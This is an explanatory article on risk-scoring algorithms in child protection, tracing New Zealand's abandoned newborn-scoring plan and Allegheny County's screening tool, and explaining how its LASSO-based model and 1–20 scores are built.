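# Risk assessment algorithms in child welfare and the New Public Analytics critique

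## How does a child protection agency decide, and where does a risk score enter?

Risk assessment algorithms in child welfare are statistical models that use past administrative records to estimate how likely a child is to suffer harm or enter foster care. Child protection agencies in several countries have tried them, and the most studied is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Supporters expect the models to make hard decisions more accurate and consistent. Critics see them as part of what the legal scholar Karen Yeung named the New Public Analytics, the spread from about 2010 of automation, algorithmic decision-making and data-driven tools in public administration. They object that such tools manage risk in advance by ranking families on their own characteristics, which draws attention away from poverty, housing and other conditions a family does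 not control.

To judge that complaint, we need to know which decisions a score can influence and how people make those decisions without one. In the United States, the states are mainly responsible for protecting children, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Welfare* (2026), while Congress shapes their work through funding and the conditions attached to it. Legal definitions and standards of proof therefore differ from state to state, though the order of events is mostly the same.

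### From the hotline to the court

A case usually starts with a call to a hotline. Professionals such as teachers and police officers make about seven in ten reports, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*, an annual federal report on state data. A hotline worker records the allegation and decides whether to have it investigated ("screen it in") or not ("screen it out"), using the caller's account and whatever is in the agency's own files. The worker doesn't need proof at this stage. According to the Child Welfare Information Gateway, staff screen a report in when they have enough information to suggest that the case warrants an investigation. They may screen it out when they have too little information to follow up, or when the situation falls outside the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect, and then refer the caller to community services or the police.

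More than half of all reports end at screening. Agencies received an estimated 4.365 million reports in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. These figures come from *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal data by Child Welfare Monitor, a blog that openly opposes the recent push for less intervention.

A screened-in report normally goes to a caseworker, who visits the home and talks to the child, the parents and other people who know the family. Some reports require an urgent response. *C2.5 Completing the CPS Intake*, from the Kentucky Department for Community Based Services, requires a response within four hours to a report of a child's death or near-death. Less serious reports may instead receive an "alternative response", in which a worker assesses the family and offers services if the parent agrees. The worker does not decide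 whether maltreatment occurred, and the agency does not remove the child unless it moves the case to an investigation.

Investigators have to decide whether the child is safe now, whether the alleged maltreatment happened, and how likely future harm is, which is the question risk scores address. A child may be safe tonight and still face a high risk over the next two years, so the flow chart in the National Governors Association's *A child's journey through the child-welfare system* (2019) treats "safety concerns" and "risk" as separate items.

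Substantiation is the agency's finding that a child was maltreated. *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor, Saito and Jones, 2026) describes the standard of proof as a "preponderance of evidence", which means more likely than not. That is far below the criminal standard, and some states have accepted less. New York, for example, required only "some credible evidence" until recently. Of the children who had an investigation or alternative response in 2024, agencies substantiated maltreatment for roughly one in six (532,228). The outcome for more than half was "unsubstantiated".

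Substantiations partly reflect what agencies do, so it is uncertain how much they reveal about what happened to a child. New Jersey's substantiation rate is 1.2 children per thousand and Maine's is 15.4, but the blog Child Welfare Monitor says it is hard to believe that Maine has over ten times as much abuse and neglect. Finkelhor and colleagues warn against comparing states, because their laws and procedures differ. The blog also cites research in which a hotline report alone predicted later reports and developmental problems almost as well as a substantiated report did.

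Substantiation does not automatically lead to services or removal. Of the 532,228 children, 296,738 received services. The Congressional Research Service reports that 84 percent of all children who received services after an investigation or other response were living at home.

An agency needs a court's approval to keep a child out of the home for any length of time. Most of the 8,170 young people in out-of-home care in Kentucky in June 2024 had entered care through a report, an investigation that found enough safety concerns, and a petition to a judge (Kentucky Legislative Research Commission, 2024). Federal foster care funding typically requires a judge to find that staying at home is contrary to the child's welfare and that the agency made reasonable efforts to avoid foster care. In an emergency, the child may already be in care when the hearing takes place. A judge who finds the home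 unsafe also orders visits and sets the services that parents must complete, according to a process map from the Center for Justice Innovation (2022).

Caseworkers still have considerable influence after that, but they don't make the final decision. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) studied a Midwestern system where caseworkers could only make recommendations to the district attorney's office, and the court decided whether a child went home or the parents permanently lost their rights. A 1997 federal law also requires states to move to end parental rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care.

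In fiscal year 2024, 172,600 children entered foster care, and 175,008 did in 2025, according to the Children's Bureau's *The AFCARS Dashboard*. The small rise is not evidence of a trend, because the 2025 count added Washington State's data. Callers in 2024 named about 7.7 million children. For every 100 of them, about 39 children had an investigation or other response, seven became substantiated victims, and two entered foster care. Not all the children who entered care are counted in the other groups, since some enter for other reasons, such as their own behaviour.

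### Neglect, abuse and poverty

Abuse is something a person does to a child, such as a beating or a sexual assault, while neglect is a failure to provide food, shelter, medical care or supervision. Neglect accounted for 65.4 percent of victims in 2024, compared with 15.7 percent for physical abuse and 7.7 percent for sexual abuse, according to the Child Welfare League of America's *The Nation's Children* (2026). Finkelhor and colleagues report that substantiated neglect has fallen by only 31 percent since 1993, compared with 70 percent for sexual abuse and 63 percent for physical abuse.

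Poverty can leave children in many of the same conditions as neglect. A mother who cannot pay for childcare may leave a six-year-old alone during her shift, and a family behind on its bills may live without heating. The caseworker has to work out whether the cause is indifference, lack of money or some of each. Among the children who entered foster care in 2025, agencies recorded neglect for 55 percent, inadequate housing for 10 percent and homelessness for 4 percent.

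People who know the system well disagree about how much neglect is really poverty. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted in October 2026, lists among the common critiques of the state's hotline that its neglect screening fails to distinguish poverty from neglect. Texas has narrowed its legal definition of neglect, which now requires "blatant disregard" by the parent as well as actual harm or immediate danger. Child Welfare Monitor, by contrast, regards the claim that neglect findings reflect poverty as ideology. Federal figures on entries into care cannot settle the disagreement, because most children who enter care have more than one circumstance on file. If a record lists both inadequate housing and a parent's drug use, nobody can tell from it which one persuaded the judge.

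### The two errors

An agency can err by leaving a child in danger or by intruding on a family whose child was safe. A dangerous case rated as safe is a false negative, and a safe case rated as dangerous is a false positive. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the false positive with a child who is at low risk of maltreatment but whom a model labels high risk.

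When an agency misses danger, a child can die. According to a 2026 paper in favour of predictive tools from the think tank FREOPP, people then almost always ask whether the agency had prior contact with the family, and too often it had. In those cases, the files contain earlier calls and screened-out reports, none of them alarming on its own.

The state intervenes in family life very often, but needless intervention rarely prompts an inquiry. The Network for Public Health Law's *Equity Concerns and Recommendations to Support Fair Practices* (2025) reports that an estimated 37.4 percent of American children, and 53 percent of Black children, go through a child protection investigation before they turn eighteen. The unsubstantiated cases can't all be counted as mistakes, because in some the maltreatment was real but the evidence was missing. And when a court removes a child, no one can observe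 what would have happened at home.

An agency that only becomes more cautious will miss fewer children in danger but investigate more safe families, and becoming less cautious has the opposite effect. Take an invented hotline with 100 reports, ten of them about children in real danger. If staff investigate 80, they might reach nine of the ten and disturb 71 safe families. If they investigate 30, they might reach six and disturb 24. To do better on both counts, they need to sort the reports better, so that 30 investigations reach, say, eight of the children and disturb 22 safe families. The federal government promises this improvement from predictive models. In *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026), the Administration for Children and Families, which funds much of this work, says the tools can divert low-risk families from the system and flag high-risk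 cases for immediate attention. Whether they sort reports well enough to do so has to be tested.

### Four ways to reach a judgment

A worker using professional judgment weighs the facts of a case based on training and experience, and no formula determines the decision. The worker can consider details that no form covers. But two workers can interpret the same facts differently, and the Children's Bureau's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) calls unaided judgment prone to error, particularly in agencies with high staff turnover and large caseloads.

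A checklist tool replaces part of that weighing with a rule. Kentucky's hotline staff use a form from the Structured Decision Making family. The Kentucky Department for Community Based Services' *C2.3 Acceptance Criteria* describes the form as having two components, screening and response priority. The worker ticks each maltreatment criterion that the allegation meets. If it meets at least one, the worker screens the report in; otherwise, the agency does not accept it for investigation. The procedure makes staff apply the same criteria to every report, but it does not estimate a probability.

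An actuarial tool is based on statistics from past cases. Its designers find which facts went together with a later outcome, such as a new report, and give each fact a weight. A worker then scores the present case. On a made-up form, an earlier report might add two points and a child under two one point, and a total of five might put the family in the "high risk" band. The total reflects how often harm followed in similar past cases, but it does not establish anything about this particular parent.

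Predictive risk models are the automated form of actuarial assessment. Software takes the facts from records the agency already holds and computes the score without a worker filling in a form. Saxena and colleagues write that risk then becomes a function of client characteristics in earlier cases and their relation to the outcome the designers chose to predict. According to the *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, a document filed with North Carolina's legislature, hotline and safety assessments use what a caller or an investigator has just learned, while a predictive model brings up patterns from existing data. Two families with the same allegation against them can therefore get very different scores because their histories differ. Supporters see this as an advantage. Another common critique on Kentucky's list is that hotline staff do not link repeated reports, which software can do easily.

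The Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) reports that most American agencies still rely on manual forms, and that the questions and weights in those forms have "minimal predictive accuracy". The same document recommends replacing the forms with predictive models, so this assessment comes from an advocate of those models.

### Where scores enter

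Only a handful of agencies had adopted predictive models by August 2026. That month, the federal government funded ten three-year pilots, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. The best-known use of these models is at screening. Cheng and colleagues note that the AFST has assisted Allegheny County's hotline workers with screening since the summer of 2016.

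Agencies can also use scores during an investigation. In a statewide pilot that StateScoop described in December 2025, hotline workers were to see risk scores when they prioritised new reports, and supervisors were to see scores and case histories for open cases. A supervisor who sees a high score might review a case again before the investigator closes it.

A third use is to offer families early help. The Children's Bureau invited states to use predictive analytics to find children at imminent risk of entering care, who qualify for its foster care prevention programme. This may be the gentlest use, but the programme's services must address mental health, substance abuse or parenting skills, according to the Congressional Research Service, so they do not include paying a family's rent.

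Removal remains a judge's decision under the legal tests above. Alex Adams, the federal official in charge of the pilots, told StateScoop that they concern "decision support, not decision making". Still, some of that support will come close to the decision itself. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* lists placement and reunification among the choices its platform should inform. Even a score that only hotline staff see can affect who loses a child. If a worker screens in a report because of a high score, when it would otherwise have gone no further, an investigator visits the home, and the findings may end up in a petition to the court.

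## How did statistical prediction come into child protection?

Child protection agencies wanted to make decisions more consistent long before they had the data for statistical prediction. In the 1980s, social work researchers experimented with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from experienced practitioners. A rule might call for an urgent visit if the child is a baby and a parent has injured a sibling. Such a program could give every worker the same advice, but it could not check whether the rules were right.

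Agencies began to adopt formal risk assessment in the 1990s, according to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*. Some of the new checklists had the same weakness as the expert systems, because professionals had chosen the risk factors by consensus. Actuarial forms dealt with this by relying on past cases. But a worker still had to fill in the form, and the Administration for Children and Families says that manual tools are slow and open to human error and influence. A worker who already believes a family is dangerous can interpret ambiguous questions in a way that raises the score.

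Computerised records offered an alternative to the form. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, a teaching case for public officials, Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022) trace the new models to Emily Putnam-Hornstein, a California researcher. In 2011 she used a handful of variables to predict which children would come into contact with child protection before age five. New Zealand's government held far more information about many of the country's families and was looking for a way to use it.

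### New Zealand's plan to score newborns

The government presented the problem as child deaths. Its White Paper for Vulnerable Children of October 2012 cited a UNICEF ranking that put New Zealand third worst of 27 rich countries for child deaths from maltreatment. Three-quarters of the children killed between 2002 and 2008 were under five, and many had suffered abuse or neglect for a long time. Ballantyne (2021) considers these figures alongside the government's finances in *Not on My Watch!*, a thesis on the episode. The National Party had taken office in 2008, during the global financial crisis, and its finance minister, Bill English, was committed to restraining spending. Under its "social investment" policy, the state would spend on carefully chosen people now to reduce what they would cost it later.

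Both motives favoured prediction. In a 2011 discussion paper, the government said that 163,000 children, or 15 percent of the total, were vulnerable, and argued that agencies were helping families too late and wasting money on false positives. Officials spoke of "million-dollar kids". The website of SAS, which sells analytics software, quotes Paula Bennett, the minister for social development, as saying that her ministry was taking the approach to data that companies had taken for decades. Reimagining Social Work, a blog by social work academics and practitioners, called predictive modelling a "simple and seductive idea" because it promised both to prevent harm and to save taxpayers' money.

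The ministry worked with a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist then at the University of Auckland. The team linked benefit records with child protection records for children whose families had received a benefit before the child's fifth birthday. Each time a child entered or re-entered the benefit system, a new "spell" began, and the model estimated the chance of substantiated maltreatment by age five. Bukowitz and O'Loughlin report that the researchers started with 224 variables and kept 132. These included the share of the last two years that the caregiver had spent on unemployment benefit and the criminal record of the caregiver's partner. According to the New Zealand Family Violence Clearinghouse's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* (2015), 45 percent of the variables described the main caregiver, 37 percent the partner and 18 percent children.

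The researchers tested the model on 103,397 spells belonging to 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006. Agencies had substantiated maltreatment for one in eight of these children by age five. For children under two, the AUC was 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Social Investment Agency's *Vulnerable children*, an official summary, likens this to the strength of mammograms in detecting breast cancer. The comparison is more favourable to the model than it looks, because a doctor can follow a worrying mammogram with a biopsy, but no test can show whether a parent is going to hurt a child.

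Keddell (2016), in *Substantiation Decision-Making and Risk Prediction in Child Protection Systems*, reports that 48 percent of children in the highest-scoring tenth had a substantiated finding of maltreatment within five years. That is nearly four times the average for the group, but slightly more than half of those children had no finding. A second model covered all births rather than only families on benefits. Of the 5 percent of children it scored highest, 31.6 percent had a substantiated finding by age five. Some of that drop is to be expected, since maltreatment findings are rarer in the whole population than among families on benefits. The three strongest predictors were time on a benefit, a parent's own contact with child protection as a child, and substantiated maltreatment of a sibling.

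Vaithianathan's team wanted a high score to lead to an offer of help, which parents could refuse. But their model could score a baby whom nobody had reported and who showed no sign of harm, whereas earlier actuarial forms scored a family after somebody had reported it. The White Paper's literature review had found no other country or state using automated prediction for this purpose.

### The study a minister stopped

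To test whether the scores were accurate for newborns, the ministry designed a two-year observational study of the roughly 60,000 babies due in 2015. McLean's *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*, in the *Otago Daily Times*, described the plan from documents the ministry had released. Researchers would score each baby using linked maternity, benefit and child protection data, and update the links every week or fortnight. After two years, they would check how many of the high-risk babies had come to the attention of the authorities. The design only worked if nobody acted on the scores, because successfully helping a high-scoring family would make a correct prediction look wrong.

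In November 2014, Anne Tolley, the new minister for social development, received a briefing paper on the plan. She wrote on it, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats," and told officials to stop immediately. The ministry withdrew its application to the ethics committee. The annotated paper became public in July 2015, and newspapers and broadcasters covered it heavily.

Tolley took the plan to mean that the ministry would withhold services from children it believed to be in danger. Tim Dare, a philosopher who had written the ministry's ethical review of the model, replied that the children would have received the same services as they would have without a study. He was right about that, and Bukowitz and O'Loughlin agree that the ministry never meant to withhold anything. But his reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Russell Wills, the children's commissioner, thought no ethics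 committee would accept a failure to intervene where risk was high, and the ministry had listed the same problem in its application. Once officials have a list of the babies they think are most likely to be abused, they have to justify carrying on as usual. Acting on the list would also have been hard to justify, because most of the families on it might have done nothing wrong.

The ministry had also commissioned scientific reviews from two academics, who disagreed sharply. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at the University of Otago, wanted the whole project stopped. He attributed child abuse mainly to poverty and the problems that come with it, and thought that predicting abuse slightly better was "of little value" and largely an "excuse for inaction". He argued that programmes that reduce abuse also improve children's health and education, so it made little sense to reserve them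 for families with high scores. Aron Shlonsky, a professor of social work at the University of Melbourne, called the research plan "very compelling". He expected prediction to reduce individual bias and to help most where services were scarce. But he warned that targeting could lead to fewer services for everyone else, and that prediction would be in vain unless effective help followed.

Tolley had wider doubts, which she explained to Bukowitz and O'Loughlin in 2021. She thought the bureaucrats and academics who developed the tool knew little about everyday conditions in the community, and said she could already name the ten families in her own electorate who worried the ministry most. She also did not know what an official could say when visiting a family that had a high score but had done nothing wrong. Brendan Boyle, who ran the ministry, came to think it had tried to add a new technology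 to existing practice without preparing its social workers or the public. The ministry may also have lacked the staff to help all the families the model would have flagged.

The model in New Zealand ended more slowly than Bukowitz and O'Loughlin suggest when they conclude that the political reaction ended it. In 2014 the ministry had begun a separate project on children who had already been reported. Its child protection service received reports about some 100,000 children a year and referred more than 41 percent of those reported in 2014 for further assessment. Rea and Erasmus (2017), in *Report of the Enhancing Intake Decision-Making Project*, describe how the ministry built a "Background Risk Indicator" and tested it with social workers from the national contact centre. The social workers made decisions on summaries of cases that were not live, and could change those decisions after seeing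 the indicator.

Rea and Erasmus concluded that the model could improve decisions. According to VINE's *Predictive risk modelling trialled for child protection intake decision-making* (2017), they also found that it would refer more Māori children than existing practice did, and they could not say why. In October 2017 officials had not decided whether to use the model. A Labour-led coalition took power that month and began to review the social investment policy. New Zealand's lasting response was to set up teams of officials from several ministries who shared information about families, which had been much of the algorithm's purpose.

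### Why Allegheny County said yes

Vaithianathan's group, by then based at Auckland University of Technology, won a contract with Allegheny County in the autumn of 2014, within months of Tolley's refusal. The county had asked that year for proposals on how to make better use of its data (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2019). It wanted to make decisions efficiently and consistently, direct public resources fairly to its most vulnerable clients, and improve residents' health and safety. It had not specifically asked for a child abuse model. The researchers, who included Putnam-Hornstein, proposed predictive risk modelling for children named in reports of abuse or neglect, and in mid-2015 the county's child maltreatment hotline became the project's focus.

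Allegheny County already had a system that joined its records on child protection, mental health, drug treatment and homelessness, which most agencies lacked. Hotline staff could look up everyone named in a report. The developers argued that this was too much to read in the time available, and that nothing ensured that two workers would use it in the same way. One worker might order an investigation because of a father's recent trouble with the law, while another ignored the same fact about a different father. Intake staff make more than 80 decisions a day, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), and a score that always used the same facts with the same weights looked like a remedy.

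The developers also used the county's own records as evidence. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, and these cases made up 17 percent of the county's reports in 2015. Staff decide whether to investigate the rest, and between April 2010 and May 2016 they screened out 52 percent of 116,436 such discretionary referrals. The developers followed children from the earlier part of that period for two years.

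| First decision | Named in a new report within two years | Placed in care within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 45% | 13% |
| Screened out | 53% | 5% |

These figures show that many families come back to the agency, but not that staff had sorted them badly, since a neighbour may call twice about the same cold flat. Children whom staff screened in were also more than twice as likely to enter care. This could mean that workers recognised the more serious cases, or that an investigation makes removal more likely. A formula can also be consistent without being accurate, because it can make the same mistake about every family of a certain kind. Still, the argument that staff decisions were inconsistent gave the county a good reason to look for a decision aid.

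Using the model at the hotline avoided many of the problems that had ended the New Zealand plan. Someone had already voiced concern about each child, staff had to make a decision anyway, and nobody would score newborns on a benefit roll. The developers stressed that the model would inform screeners and never replace them. Before launch, the county also ordered an ethical review from Dare and from Eileen Gambrill of the University of California at Berkeley. Both were listed among the researchers in the consortium that had won the contract, so the review was not independent of the project. For the evaluations, the county hired Stanford University and a consultancy, Hornby Zeller Associates, both from outside the consortium.

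Local and national foundations helped pay for the work. The AFST went live in August 2016, and in December 2018 the county replaced it with a second version that used different data and predicted a different outcome.

### From one county to others

Allegheny's tool spread largely through the people who had built it. Douglas County in Colorado began developing a decision aid in 2017 with Vaithianathan's Centre for Social Data Analytics in Auckland. The centre's *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) shows that the designers drew on the ethical advice from Pennsylvania. Two other Colorado counties, Larimer and Arapahoe, also adopted such tools. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that gives supervisors information about investigations already under way. *Recognize* (Brodsky,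 2026), a FREOPP paper in favour of these tools, also reports their use in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, and in a statewide system in Idaho.

A working example seems to have mattered a lot. Putnam-Hornstein told a journalist that every sector looks for an "initial example" and that New Zealand provided the first. Werewolf's *Is big data really able to predict child abuse?* (2015) published her remark two months after the public learned that Tolley had halted the newborn study. The New Zealand project had become a model for agencies abroad even though its own government would not put it into practice.

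Commercial products developed separately. In Florida, the nonprofit Eckerd and the software company Mindshare developed Rapid Safety Feedback, which flags open cases that resemble past cases with serious injuries or deaths. By 2015 several other states had adopted it, though some agencies later withdrew. Companies still have good reason to encourage demand. In August 2026, days after the federal government announced its grants for predictive tools, the research contractor Mathematica told agencies in *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) that child welfare was "at an inflection point". But in the best-known cases, New Zealand and Allegheny, public officials worked with university researchers.

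In England, the government set up ContactPoint, a national database for sharing information about children, in 2004. It closed the database in 2010 amid worries about security, privacy, cost and effectiveness, but local councils kept linking their own records. During the 2010s, councils including Hackney, Thurrock and Bristol used or tried systems meant to identify families likely to need help, while central government was cutting council funding. Some Danish officials had similar ambitions. Ballantyne finds in comparative research that budget pressure pushed governments in several countries towards such data systems.

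It is hard to say how many American agencies have followed. The American Civil Liberties Union found in a 2021 survey that agencies in 26 states had considered predictive tools and agencies in 11 were using them. In December 2025, 21 state and local agencies attended a federal meeting on the subject, and StateScoop reported that those with counties using the models came from only four states: California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania. The two counts aren't comparable, because the meeting was not a census and definitions of a predictive tool vary. They do suggest that ten years after Allegheny's launch, most agencies had considered the idea but not acted on it.

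Access to linked records helps explain why only some agencies have adopted the models, since child deaths happen everywhere and cuts are common. Erin Dalton, who runs Allegheny's Department of Human Services, told StateScoop that other states fear their data is too poor. In her experience, the ability to share data between agencies matters more than its quality. New Zealand and Allegheny both had linked records before they had a model, and much of the case for prediction in each was that the state already owned the information and was wasting it.

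Child deaths added urgency, but they are so rare that a model has few to learn from. The New Zealand team therefore predicted substantiation, which is far more common but a less certain sign of harm. Budgets clearly influenced the work in New Zealand, where ministers talked openly about future costs. In Allegheny, the pressure was more a shortage of staff time. The developers' case against unaided judgment was also strongest there, and Dalton still makes it, saying "The gut isn't just that good at this". That case is much weaker for scoring newborns, because no worker was making a decision that needed correcting.

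### Federal money arrives

Federal promotion came too late to explain the early adopters, but it may well decide what happens next. In November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families*, which directed the Administration for Children and Families to expand states' use of technology, including predictive analytics. The December meeting followed, and on 5 March 2026 the agency published its issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*. (Its later press release gives the year of the brief as 2025, which is a mistake.)

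In the brief, the agency suggests using predictive models beyond hotline screening, to monitor families whose children remain at home, assign staff, recruit foster carers and match them with children. It states outright that automated models are more accurate than manual forms. It is more cautious about their effects, saying that randomised trials and other studies indicate that the tools "have the potential to" improve safety and reduce disparities.

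The Children's Bureau set total funding at $6 million in its notice inviting applications, with $400,000 to $600,000 for each of the ten three-year pilots. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply. Alex Adams, the official in charge, said that counties had tested promising uses and that the government now wanted states to scale them up. StateScoop counted 21 applications. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the winners as eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in Oklahoma.

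The government also has a motive that played little part in the earlier history. Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) connects the grants to a national shortage of foster homes. The administration wants one available home for every child in care, which means recruiting more carers or taking fewer children into care. It expects prediction to reduce the number taken by diverting low-risk families. But it also expects high-risk children to be placed more quickly, so the number in care could rise or fall.

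Agencies that receive the grants must involve families and community groups, monitor their models and evaluate the results. To the extent that the law allows such a ban, they may not spend the money on research related to diversity, equity, inclusion or accessibility. This may leave some agencies unsure whether they can use the money to check a model for racial disparities, even though the funding agency advertises smaller disparities as a benefit.

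Each pilot recipient gets about $200,000 a year, a small sum for a state agency. States could get more from a standing arrangement under which the federal government pays half of certain state technology costs, with no overall limit. Adams told StateScoop that every state could use it for predictive risk modelling without waiting for another round of grants.

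## How is a risk score built, and what does it predict?

Agencies that take this money will have to decide what their models should predict, which records to use and what to show staff. The AFST is a useful example because its developers have described most of these decisions. Hotline staff were still using it in October 2026, according to Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

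The county does not state there which version they use. The latest version anyone names is Version 3, which Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, date to July 2019. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit of the tool's design, gives a later date for Version 3 and reports that a lightly revised Version 2 was still in use in July 2021. The auditors probably number the updates differently. A list of documents from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services covers only Versions 1 and 2. Version 2, which went live in late 2018, is therefore the most recent version outsiders can follow step by step, using the methodology report by its developers, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

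### The records and the families in them

Version 2 used the county's linked records on child protection, jail, juvenile probation, and mental health and drug treatment, as well as birth certificates. It left out the welfare benefit records used in Version 1 because the benefit data had changed over time and no longer matched the data behind the original model. It also left out most mental health diagnoses for a similar reason, though the ACLU reports that Version 3 brought diagnoses back.

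The developers arranged the records in a table with one row for each child in each referral (a report to the hotline), so a child reported three times had three rows. Referrals from April 2010 to July 2014 produced 82,211 rows covering 46,507 children. The developers followed every child until July 2016, which gave them at least two years of follow-up after each referral.

The model's developers kept only the 45,801 rows in which staff had screened the child in, discarding almost half the table. The score therefore estimates how likely removal is if the agency investigates. That is a sensible thing to estimate at a hotline, but the county now applies the model to every family that callers report. Staff had screened in families because something about them seemed worrying, so the model has to extrapolate when it scores the kind they used to turn away. If a mother's old jail record was associated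 with removal among families that staff already found worrying, it may be a much weaker predictor for a family about whom a neighbour has made one vague call.

### The target and the inputs

For every row, the developers recorded a 1 if a court-ordered removal followed within two years of the referral and a 0 if it did not. This outcome is the model's target, and the fitting procedure only searches for combinations of inputs associated with a 1.

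In Version 1, one model predicted removal and a second predicted whether callers would report a screened-out child again. Staff saw the higher of the two scores. Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons for dropping the second model. A high score could come from a custody dispute in which one parent kept calling. Referral is also the stage at which Black children are most over-represented, so a model that predicts referrals reproduces that pattern. Screeners found that the cases the second model ranked highly often did not seem to need an investigation. When the developers compared scores with hospital injuries, the second model added nothing to the removal model.

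Each row also had 451 inputs. Some are counts, such as the number of referrals about the child in the past 90 days or the months a parent spent in the county jail in the past year. Others are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the child is under one, whether the caller alleged drug use by a caregiver, whether the call came in before noon, whether the mother smoked before the pregnancy, and whether she was married. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that race is not an input. Even without the benefit records, the model uses information about poverty, including a poverty rate, presumably that of the family's neighbourhood, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth.

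When the data for an input are missing, the software enters a zero, although for many types of input an extra variable marks the data as missing. This can be risky because a zero can be mistaken for real data. After the launch of Version 1, faulty live database queries returned zeros for facts that were on file, so some screeners saw wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

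### Fitting the model

The developers put 70 percent of the rows into a training set and kept the rest for testing. They fitted the model with a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the inputs for one child, b₁ to bₖ are the weights, and b₀ is the constant. The sum z can be any number, so a second step squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

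p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where e is about 2.718. A sum of zero gives a probability of 50 percent, a large positive sum gives one close to 100 percent, and a large negative sum gives one close to zero.

The county supplies the real weights on request but does not publish them, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the constant is −2.5 and the weights are 0.4 for each referral in the past year, 0.7 for a child under one, and 0.6 for a parent who has been in jail. A baby with two referrals in the past year and a parent who has been in jail gets −2.5 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = −0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. Without the jail record, the sum is −1.0 and the probability is 27 percent. The record can raise the probability simply because removal was more common among families with such a record in past cases, even if the parent's time in jail never put the baby in danger.

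With 451 inputs, many of them overlapping, ordinary logistic regression tends to pick up accidents. If three children in the training set whose fathers were over 40 happened to enter care, the method will find a use for that fact. The developers therefore used a version called LASSO, which charges a price for every weight. It chooses the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σ |bⱼ|

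The first part adds up the errors over all n rows, where yᵢ is 1 if child i entered care and 0 if not. It grows when the model gives a low probability to the outcome that occurred. The second part is a penalty, the sum of the sizes of the weights multiplied by λ. When λ is high, giving weight to an input that predicts little would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the errors, so that input's weight becomes exactly zero.

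To choose λ, the developers split the training rows into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and checked it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been used as the check. According to the ACLU's auditors, they then chose the largest λ at which the model still ranked children about as well as it did with the best-performing λ. This left 126 inputs with nonzero weights.

Douglas County's tool and others like it are built in much the same way. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a Colorado model from the same research group that also uses LASSO to predict removal within two years. The model uses only child welfare records, and about 70 percent of the families in the study had any earlier history it could use.

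### From a probability to a score for the household

Hotline staff see a score from 1 to 20 instead of the predicted probability. To create the scores, the developers ranked the predictions and divided them into twenty equal groups, so each score covers 5 percent of the children. A score of 20 means that the child's predicted probability would have been in the top 5 percent among the referrals used in development, which date from 2010 to 2014.

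A score thus shows how a referral ranks against others. A score of 20 does not mean that a child is twice as likely to enter care as a child with a 10, or that removal is 95 percent likely. In the developers' test, about 55 percent of the referrals with a score of 20 ended in removal within two years. The cutoffs for each score also stay fixed when the families change, so if reported families became poorer or had more contact with other services, more than a twentieth of them could score 20 without any child being in greater danger.

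The software scores every child on the referral, but the screener sees only the highest score. If a five-year-old scores 6 and her fifteen-year-old brother scores 18, the household's score is 18, even if the caller was worried about the girl. One argument for using the highest score is that an investigator who visits will assess all the children anyway. But it raises household scores, especially for large families. Fifteen percent of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of two children scored 18 or more would be 1 − 0.85², or 28 percent, and with four children it would be 48 percent. The real effect is smaller because siblings share parents and so tend to have similar scores, but it is still visible in the county's figures, where the rule for high scores covers 24 percent of referrals.

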